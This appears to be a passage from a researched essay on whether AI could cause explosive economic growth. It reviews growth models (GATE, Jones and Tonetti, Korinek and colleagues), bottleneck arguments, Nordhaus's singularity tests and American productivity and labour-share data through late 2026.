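Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the economic loop in a larger model in which tasks substitute less easily for one another. Investment pays for computing power, which is used to train AI systems that can do more tasks and to run the "digital workers" that do them. The digital workers raise output, which allows more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses the investments that make people best off over time. In the default version, the planner knows how automation will unfold.

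*GATE* differs from the network model's baseline in several ways.

| | Network model's baseline | GATE's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI does | Fixed in each sector | Rises with computing power, up to 100% |
| Elasticity between tasks | 1 | About 0.6 |
| Return to software research | About 1 | 1.25, with a limit of a 10,000-fold gain |
| Return to hardware research | 5 | 5.2, with a limit of a 100,000-fold gain |
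| General technology | Improves, partly through AI | Constant |

In GATE, research also responds weakly to spending. Doubling spending on chip research initially raises the rate of progress by only about 10%, because λ is 0.14. The cost of expanding the stock of chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion.

Epoch AI's model assumes that AI can do every task in the economy once its training reaches about 3 × 10^36 operations, after adjusting for better algorithms. That is roughly 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI took this figure from Ajeya Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible. This setting is among those that affect the model's results most.

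The main result is that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks left to humans to slow growth more.

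A short calculation suggests why they don't. With an elasticity of about 0.6 and workers who move freely to the tasks that AI can't do, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks multiplies the economy's total labour by at most 2.5. At 50% the limit is 5.8, and at 70% it is 21. Human tasks impose a limit at every stage, but the limit rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks, so output can grow very fast while automation is spreading. If automation stopped at 30%, growth would fade once the economy had used up the 2.5-fold gain.

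Potlogea and Ho then made the model's assumptions more pessimistic. They reduced the payoff to AI research, had investors assign a 50% chance to AI never doing more than 30% of tasks, and prevented workers from changing tasks at all. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the quickest East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. It still became explosive at around full automation.

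GATE's investment figures are much harder to believe. In the default run, the best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, nearly a quarter of world output. The model starts from actual spending of about $200 billion a year. Adding investors' doubts and the lower payoff to research reduces the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that the model may be missing something investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given the roughly hundredfold gap. They also call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

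GATE's results are therefore better evidence about the order of events than about dates, and Epoch AI recommends reading them that way. They show that growth could become explosive well before AI can do everything, provided that computing power and automation both increase quickly. They are not evidence against a singularity, because GATE excludes one by design. Epoch AI kept general technology constant partly because letting it improve with research would often have produced hyperbolic growth, which would leave consumption with no upper bound and cause the planner's calculation to fail. Keeping technology constant lowers GATE's growth rates, while assuming that digital workers can replace people in physical jobs without needing robots raises them.

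### A century of progress in a decade

Technology could advance much faster even if no loop runs away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, estimates the research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress, at the recent rate, into ten years. Using an idea production function with both kinds of diminishing returns, they find that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Human research effort now grows by about 4% a year.

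MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. In their conservative case, AI first matches people's combined research effort when laboratories can no longer enlarge their training runs, and better software doesn't speed up further software progress. Over the next ten years, better algorithms still multiply AI's research effort 10,000-fold, and more computing power for running AI multiplies it another thousandfold. The total increase is ten-million-fold, or about fivefold every year. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

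A simple version of the equation gives similar answers. If λ is 1 and research effort has been growing by 4% a year, an M-fold rise in effort over ten years produces

25 × ln(1 + 0.04 × (M − 1)/k)

years of ordinary progress, where k is the continuous growth rate of effort, or ln M divided by 10. A 600-fold rise gives 91 years and a ten-million-fold rise gives 310. The exponent β does not appear, because the 4% growth in research effort has been just enough to offset the rising difficulty of ideas, whatever its exact size.

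Research effort in this calculation grows exponentially, and technology eventually does too. If effort rises fivefold a year, the pace of progress levels off at 40 times its present rate. This requires only that research effort keep growing very fast for ten years, whatever the cause. r does not have to exceed 1, and no quantity becomes infinite.

Duplicated work would reduce the gains. With λ at 0.5, the same two increases in effort produce about 45 and 220 years of progress. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials, some of which can't be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in AI research effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative case still exceeds that figure by a factor of a thousand. They based this allowance on judgement rather than measurement. It is enough if experiments slow research by some fixed factor, but if experiments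 limit how fast research can go, no increase in AI research effort would be enough.

They reply that progress is an average over many fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug trials lagged behind. They also expect that researchers with so much AI help would design much better experiments and learn more from existing data. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human research effort. This is plausible for knowledge but less certain for output, which also depends on the slower fields.

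Even a century of progress in ten years would not necessarily produce explosive growth. At the recent average of 0.9% a year, American TFP grows by a factor of about 2.5 in a century. Fitting that gain into a decade would require TFP growth of about 9% a year, and output would grow about 14% a year if buildings and equipment kept up. The economy would nearly quadruple in ten years, but its growth rate would still be well below the 30% threshold. Three centuries of progress in the same decade would raise output growth to roughly 50% a year, even though the equation contains no singularity.

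## Bottlenecks and limits

Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but the people who use them are not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls tasks like that decision weak links, and they are the basis of the strongest economic case against runaway growth.

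### Baumol's mechanism

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when some kinds of work become more productive and others don't. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players would leave if their pay didn't keep up with other jobs, so live music becomes more expensive relative to factory goods. If people are unwilling to give it up for something cheaper, they spend a growing share of their income on work that isn't becoming more productive, and a growing share of the workforce does it. Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

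In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers start out split equally between two kinds of task, and the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5. Productivity grows 10% a year in one kind of task and stays constant in the other, and workers move to wherever they add most to output.

| Year | Productivity of the improving tasks | Workers doing them | Total output | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
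| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 4 | 33 | 1.8 | 3.3% |
| 48 | 100 | 9 | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| 97 | 10,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.1% |

Total growth is 10% multiplied by the share of workers who still do the improving tasks, so it slows as workers leave those tasks. Even if those tasks became infinitely productive, output would only reach four times its original level. It would double because half the tasks would no longer need labor, and double again when the 50 workers freed from them moved to the other half.

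Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain when nobody changes jobs. If the tasks that become infinitely productive account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Work that becomes free | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
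| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

If the elasticity were 1 or more, the gain would be infinite in every row. Jones's published essay also contains the 19% figure for the gain from replacing all cognitive labour, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

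That 19% is a low estimate, because the formula ignores any work the displaced workers might do next. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each receive a third of income. If every displaced worker moved to physical work and did it as well as the existing workers, output would rise 48%. Once investment had caught up with the larger physical workforce, output would be 2.7 times its original level. The gain is finite, but large enough that retraining and investment matter as much as the weak links do.

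### What automation did in the past

The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from earlier research. The studies they cite estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. Part of that substitution comes from firms using cheap capital to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

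Computers provide some direct evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would explain this, because the price of computing would then fall faster than its use grows. Nordhaus's estimate for consumer spending since 1929 was also below 1. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

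To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They combined these figures with official data on output and inputs and found that machines had improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had.

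They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. TFP growth in American business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Better machines would have made the work they already did very cheap, but the remaining human work would have limited total output. Most of the growth therefore came from automating new tasks, which is a reason to expect faster growth if AI speeds up automation.

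The historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. The task lists also contain only work that existed throughout the period. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task, so ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor counts as tilling the soil.

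### Growth that explodes slowly

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, better technology speeds up automation, which speeds up research. They ran the model once with machines improving at their past rate across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people at a given task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
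| Initial growth of income per person | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both cases, but in the first the acceleration is too slow for most people alive today to notice. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper put the gain by 2060 at 19%, so the figure is sensitive to the calibration. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Different expectations about the speed of automation also contribute. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

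In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the private-business version of their model, these two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth data can't show in advance whether some tasks will always need people.

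Despite these bottlenecks, Jones said in a February 2026 talk that he expected AI to change much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward even as they delay its benefits. If production needs every link in a chain, someone can do a great deal of damage by using AI to break just one, for instance by hacking the financial system.

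### From Acemoglu's estimate to 15% growth

The best-known low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade, or less than 1% in total, as Jones and Tonetti report. By comparison, TFP has grown 0.9% a year since 1987. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in the same year and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

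Korinek and colleagues have since placed such forecasts in a single model. In a paper that Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, they model the American economy to 2030 under three assumptions about AI, but do not say how likely each assumption is.

| Change | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Comparable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Slightly above Acemoglu's |
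| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Banks and consultants in 2023; Aghion and Bunel |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Scenarios in which AI matches people at most work |

Acemoglu's estimate is now close to the bottom of the range that economists consider worth modelling. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows 15% a year. Jones is an author of both this paper and the one in which growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Both papers include weak links, but the elasticity is higher in the newer one. In the newer paper's extreme case, AI also takes over work far faster than machines ever have across American business.

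The extreme case also illustrates Baumol's mechanism. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs, such as construction and electrical work, are 34% higher. Labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the job market so far as relatively muted, even though its use has grown rapidly. The modest case predicts this, but it is not evidence against the extreme case, because the three cases differ little until after 2027. The public expects an outcome between the modest and extreme cases. When the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, the median answers implied that GDP would be about 8% higher by 2030.

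### Faster algorithms without a faster economy

A runaway in AI research might also bypass most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development. It could therefore become extremely good at algorithms, and perhaps at programming and much of mathematics, without becoming much better at running a hospital.

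Output accelerates along with algorithmic progress only if better algorithms keep improving broad capabilities. Suppose that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles each time efficiency doubles, from 10% a year to 20% and then 40%. At first, a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by 1%. If that effect halves each time efficiency doubles, to 0.5% and then 0.25%, broad capabilities grow at a steady 10% a year. If it shrinks faster, their growth slows even as algorithmic efficiency continues to accelerate.

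There are good reasons to expect the response to shrink. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, so AI gets plenty of feedback on such work, and computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Practical work often lacks both quick tests and good data. However, Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is too sharp, and skills that AI learns on checkable problems may carry over to work that is harder to judge.

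A narrow runaway would also get less help from the economic feedback loop, because if AI barely raises output, there is little extra income to spend on chips. But an AI company can grow very fast in a slow-growing economy, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue already pays for more chips and data. That revenue could support faster AI progress for some time, although the company would have to take an ever larger share of the economy's resources.

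AI research can have weak links too, apart from a possible shortage of computing power. If developing a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total only halves. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed.

### Energy, construction, politics and taste

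In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found none decisive. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 were about even, but warned against high confidence in that estimate. One of their main complaints was that critics rarely calculate how much growth a given limit would allow.

**Land, energy and physical law.** Even if machines replace workers, the supply of land stays fixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, growth accelerates under full automation only if the return to research exceeds the share of income that goes to inputs people can't increase. Kremer's condition for farming societies has the same form. Erdil and Besiroglu use a return of 0.32, so such inputs would have to receive almost a third of income to prevent acceleration.

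This reply assumes the share stays constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of 1. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land or minerals, the owners of land or minerals receive a growing share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. An input that begins with 5% of income could eventually pass one third, and acceleration would then stop. But by then the economy might already be many times larger.

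Output could grow a lot before physical law became the main constraint. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use. Even if energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow 30% a year for 26 years before energy use reached a thousand times its present level. A more immediate problem is how quickly people can build power stations and connect them to users. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the likely constraints on future computing.

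**Construction.** Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap machine workers must be for growth to exceed 30% a year without any improvement in technology:

cost of one machine worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If they save 20%, the machine must cost less than about $15,000, which is roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for enough computing power to match a human brain. Delays of a few years between investment and use lower the growth rate only slightly in their model.

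The argument's weakness is that the $15,000 covers only chips and electricity, while a machine that lays bricks or repairs pipes also needs a body. If the whole machine cost $50,000, people would have to save about 46% of output, far more than rich countries do. The argument therefore depends on cheap robots nearly as much as on cheap computing.

**Slow experiments.** Suppose a research project takes three years of thinking and two years of waiting for plants to grow. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project finishes two and a half times as fast, but further improvements in AI won't shorten it unless researchers find a quicker experiment. Similarly, AI in Korinek and colleagues' model can't do the physical tasks in research. Faster discovery then adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme case.

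They regard this as a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Researchers can also run more experiments at once, choose them better or replace some with simulations. These methods help most when experiments don't depend on one another's results, and extra researchers make little difference when each experiment has to wait for the previous one.

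**Regulation.** Governments could limit how companies train AI or where they use it. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation might prevent explosive growth. But they think this would usually require lasting coordination between countries and control over many separate developers. The rewards for breaking an agreement would be large, and the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. Vinge made much the same argument about bans on automation.

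Their reply works better against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it. A country can require a doctor to approve every prescription, or a person to sign off every building plan, without a treaty, and each such rule leaves a weak link where it applies. If most large economies kept such rules, growth could stay slow without coordination. Countries that dropped the rules would grow faster, which would put pressure on the others to follow, but voters there might accept lower growth for many years.

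Local opposition is a weaker limit, because builders who are refused one site for a data centre or power station can usually find another, with some delay and expense. Opposition would slow the whole economy only if it spread to nearly all suitable sites, or if it blocked something without a substitute, such as a power line on the only practical route.

People may still prefer human carers, musicians and athletes when machines can do the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who raise this objection don't take seriously enough the idea of an AI that can flexibly replace people across most work. Hanson's calculation for an economy that keeps a few such jobs also suggests a modest effect, but it fixes the weight of human work in production, whereas under Baumol's mechanism spending on human work would rise.

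Suppose that people initially spend 5% of their budgets on services they insist on getting from other people, and that productivity in these services never rises while productivity in everything else grows 40% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the services' share of spending passes 25% after about 11 years, and growth in total consumption then drops below 30% a year. Consumption has by then risen 25-fold. A preference for human work could therefore end explosive growth, but only after that growth had made people far richer.

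### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Bottlenecks prevent runaway growth only if they persist. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* reports that its main result, a singularity within six years, still holds with bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

To see what "fast enough" means, let h be the share of tasks that only people can do. When machines do everything else in abundance, output is limited to an amount proportional to

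(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.3, each halving of h raises this limit 2.7-fold, because people concentrate on half as many tasks. If h shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the limit rises at a constant rate, and growth can be fast but does not accelerate. Growth accelerates only if h shrinks by a rising percentage each year, which can happen if better technology speeds up automation.

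In research, Tadepalli's condition on capability sets the required speed. Each 1% improvement in technology must shrink h by more than

(1 − σ) × β/λ percent

With β and λ both equal to 1, that is 0.7% if the elasticity is 0.3 and 0.5% if it is 0.5. Automation has to spread faster when the elasticity is lower because weak links are then more restrictive.

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate condition for the whole economy, for the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Growth runs away if

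(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3% > 1

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and the 3% is the initial growth of total output. With an elasticity of 0.3, x must be above 1.75%. Jones and Tonetti start it at 1.7% in the private-business version, just below the threshold, and at 4% in the computer version.

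The result is therefore less reassuring than growth of 2.5% in 2075 suggests. If the elasticity were 0.5, the value Jones uses elsewhere, the left side of the condition would rise from about 1 to 1.3 at the same pace of automation, although other parts of the calibration would change too. A runaway can still be slow once the threshold is crossed. In the computer version, where the left side is about 2, income takes about 40 years to become infinite.

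Reaching explosive growth soon would require much faster automation. For output per person to grow 30% a year with an elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 18% of the remaining tasks every year. At that pace, the share of tasks that people do would fall from today's 19% to about 3% in ten years, and output per person would rise about 14-fold, provided that investment kept up. If the last 3% of tasks always needed people, these permanent weak links would rule out a singularity, but the economy could still have a decade of explosive growth before it slowed down.

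Automation has historically been far slower than 18% a year. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines took over about 1.6% of the remaining tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7% from 2000 to 2023. The spread of computers and the internet did not produce a lasting increase. Explosive growth within a decade or two would require AI to automate work about ten times as fast as earlier machines did.

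AI research has recently changed at least that fast. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its research led by people fell by about a quarter in the six months to August 2026, as Claude came to lead more of it. This estimate is the best evidence that AI can break with the historical pace, but it covers one company whose work is unusually well suited to AI. Jones and Tonetti also count a task as automated only if a machine does it without human involvement, which would exclude Claude's supervised work.

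Output depends on the same rate of change in the rest of the economy, above all in physical work. Korinek and colleagues do not extend their scenarios beyond 2030, largely because their model does not include rapid progress in robotics.

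## Tests in economic data

Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean that information technology makes economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. As machines took over production, a growing share of income would also go to their owners, and computers and software would make up more of the capital stock. Governments already publish figures on growth, income shares and capital, so economists can look for these changes while growth is still ordinary.

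### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2015 working paper, Nordhaus derived six signs from his model and checked them against American data. His 2021 article keeps four and replaces the other two. The table covers both lists, with the results from the working paper.

| Sign | List | American data |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | Both | No: TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly down |
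| Rising capital share | Both | Yes: up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 |
| Rising ratio of capital to output | Both | No: it fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 |
| Rising share of information capital | Both | Yes: information equipment and software grew from 1.8% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 5.3% in 2012 |
| Ever faster fall in the price of capital goods relative to wages | 2015 | No: the fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
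| Faster wage growth | 2015 | No: it slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |
| Capital that easily replaces labour | 2021 | Not tested directly in 2015 |
| More productivity growth missing from the accounts | 2021 | Some, but Nordhaus thought it small |

Nordhaus concluded both times that the singularity was not near. He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital's share of income is about 80%. That share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and by extending the trend he dated the singularity to 2100, give or take 20 years. The date depends heavily on the year the trend starts. If the share rose only 0.2 points a year, as it had since 1990, it would take about two centuries to go from near 40% to 80%. If information capital's share of assets kept growing at its average rate since 1960, it would reach 80% in the 2140s.

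Capital's share is the most informative sign in this model. Because effective capital grows faster than labour, the share rises only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, which is also the condition for growth to accelerate. Productivity growth, by contrast, could pick up for many unrelated reasons. The share is also easier to measure, since it is one sum of money divided by another and doesn't depend on how well statisticians judge the quality of new computers.

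Capital's share of income rises slowly at first, however. With an elasticity of 1.25, each 1% increase in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by 0.2%. If effective capital per worker grows 12% a year and capital's share is 40%, the share rises about 0.6 percentage points a year. The half-point a year that Nordhaus observed is therefore close to what his model predicts several decades before growth takes off, but many other changes could produce the same trend. Nordhaus counted everything except employees' pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, and he thought this measure probably overstated the rise.

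In a model with weak links, capital's share gives much less warning. In the earlier example with one worker and 10,000 machines, capital still receives only 1% of income when machines can do 90% of tasks, and about half when they can do 99%.

The test for missing productivity comes from an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official figures left out an explosion of productivity in digital services. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology, and that the gains from a tool that makes an airline more efficient are counted in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases of it came to about 2.5% of GDP. Even if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, he wrote, growth in the whole economy would be only 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10), which is not trivial next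 to average TFP growth of 1.3%. His conclusion still holds, because the error would have to keep growing to hide an acceleration.

### The Transformation Tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, revives the exercise with twelve American data series. The Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, updates the resulting Transformation Tracker monthly. The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and drops the other three in the 2021 list.

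Two of the three are hard to measure. Nobody produces regular, consistent estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, or of productivity growth that the official accounts miss. The Lab rejects the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. It might rise at first, if machines multiplied before they raised output much, and fall later as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's model supports this objection. In it, output per machine eventually rises as fast as the machines improve, and the ratio rises only if statisticians count better machines as more capital.

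The Lab added the growth of output and of output per hour, energy consumption, electricity generation, and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. It also added the share of a good's price that goes to the owners of capital anywhere along its supply chain. Suppose that, of each $100 spent on a computer, the manufacturer pays $20 to its workers, $30 to its owners and $50 to suppliers, who in turn pay $20 to workers and $30 to owners. The capital share is then 60%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without any labour, which is the feedback loop behind most models of explosive growth.

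To sort the evidence, the Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible paths for later years, with the usual random variation but the trend held flat at its 2010 level. The evidence for a transformation is "mild" if the latest one-year average is higher than at least 80% of these paths, and "strong" if it is higher than at least 95%. If the average falls in the bottom fifth, the evidence is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

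| Evidence | Series on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and output per hour; energy consumption; supply-chain capital share in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |

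The Lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were independent, two or three of the twelve would reach "mild" or higher by chance, and six would do so about 2% of the time. But several of the series overlap, so six is less surprising than that figure suggests. Both "strong" readings also continue trends that began before generative AI. The Lab holds the trend flat from 2010 so that a persistent trend will count as evidence. This is reasonable, since a transformation would prolong such trends, but it means that a "strong" reading does not indicate a break with the past.

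The neutral readings are perhaps more informative. In electronics, where machines come closest to making the components of more machines, the capital share of the supply chain is flat or falling slightly.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven series neutral, three mild and two strong in May. By July, only the balance between neutral and mild had changed. In mid-November the Lab's overview page still reported no decisive evidence. The Lab has also begun to estimate some of the value that GDP leaves out, by asking people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI. The total value to consumers grew between July 2025 and March 2026, mostly because each user valued AI more. Individual valuations then fell slightly by July 2026.

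### American figures in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026). This is fast for a rich country but within its normal range, and far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. A month earlier, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) had estimated 3.4%. It also raised its figure for second-quarter growth from 1.5% in its early estimates to 2.2% in its third estimate (BEA, 2026). These revisions are several times larger than the 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add to TFP growth, so no single quarter could confirm or refute a forecast like his.

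Axios attributed the latest revision partly to business investment in AI. A new data centre adds to GDP as soon as a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. An investment boom can therefore raise growth for a few years without the feedback that a singularity requires.

Productivity has changed less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

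The income figures are the most unusual. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. The official labor share for nonfarm businesses fell from 53.7% in the first quarter to 52.9% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

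Nordhaus's best indicator should move in this direction, but the trend is old. Employees received about 58% of income in 1970, so their share has fallen by an average of 0.15 points a year, about a third of the rate Nordhaus extrapolated. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factories overseas, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. A record low in the labour share would be much better evidence of an approaching singularity if productivity growth were rising too.

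### Did AI raise productivity in 2025?

Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effect had begun to show. Revised figures lowered job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average annual growth of 1.4% over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought the economy was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase" in which earlier efforts produce measurable output.

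Official estimates were lower. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth at 2.2% for 2025, compared with 3.0% for 2024. The bureau later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%, according to a release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%, closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate.

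*The Economist* was sceptical in an article that The Nightly ran as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and temporary employment had fallen sharply. Both changes raise average output per hour without making anyone more productive. Suppose that a tenth of all hours produce $50 each and the rest produce $100. If a fifth of the $50 hours disappear, the average rises by about 1%.

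AI could also have had an effect of this size. The same article cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Ten more users per hundred workers would add 0.5 points to productivity growth if AI saved them 5% of their time, but only 0.1 points if it saved them 1%, assuming they used the saved time as productively as the rest. Surveys measure how many workers use AI far more reliably than how much it improves their work.

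The best argument against AI as the main cause of productivity growth in 2025 is that productivity grew faster in 2024, when fewer people used AI. Growth in 2025 was also no higher than the 2.2% average for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019. The BLS (2026) raised that average from 2.0% after finding that people worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated.

Total factor productivity grew only 0.8% in 2025, slightly less than its average since 1987, so most of the rise in output per hour came from more capital per worker and a more skilled workforce. AI may still have contributed, since the accounts treat software and data centres as capital. But the slow productivity growth is evidence against the more specific claim that AI had already made the economy better at turning inputs into output.

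### The signs Vinge expected

Vinge expected lasting unemployment, beyond that caused by people moving between industries. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That was low by historical standards, although employers had almost stopped adding workers.

Vinge's expectation that automation would reach higher levels of work has more support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records to track employment at 25,000 firms, and compares occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The table gives yearly employment growth since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

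| Workers | Occupations least exposed to AI | Occupations most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

Employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service workers, but has grown among young home health aides. Young workers' employment growth is weakest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and shows no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing workers. But the youngest group was only 7.4% of the sample, and researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found similar differences by age, but they were no larger at firms that encouraged the use of AI. Another study attributed the American pattern to remote work.

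Vinge also thought ideas would spread ever faster. Generative AI has spread quickly, but surveys now give conflicting results on whether its use at work is still growing. Two show the share of workers who use it approaching half, and another shows a fall.

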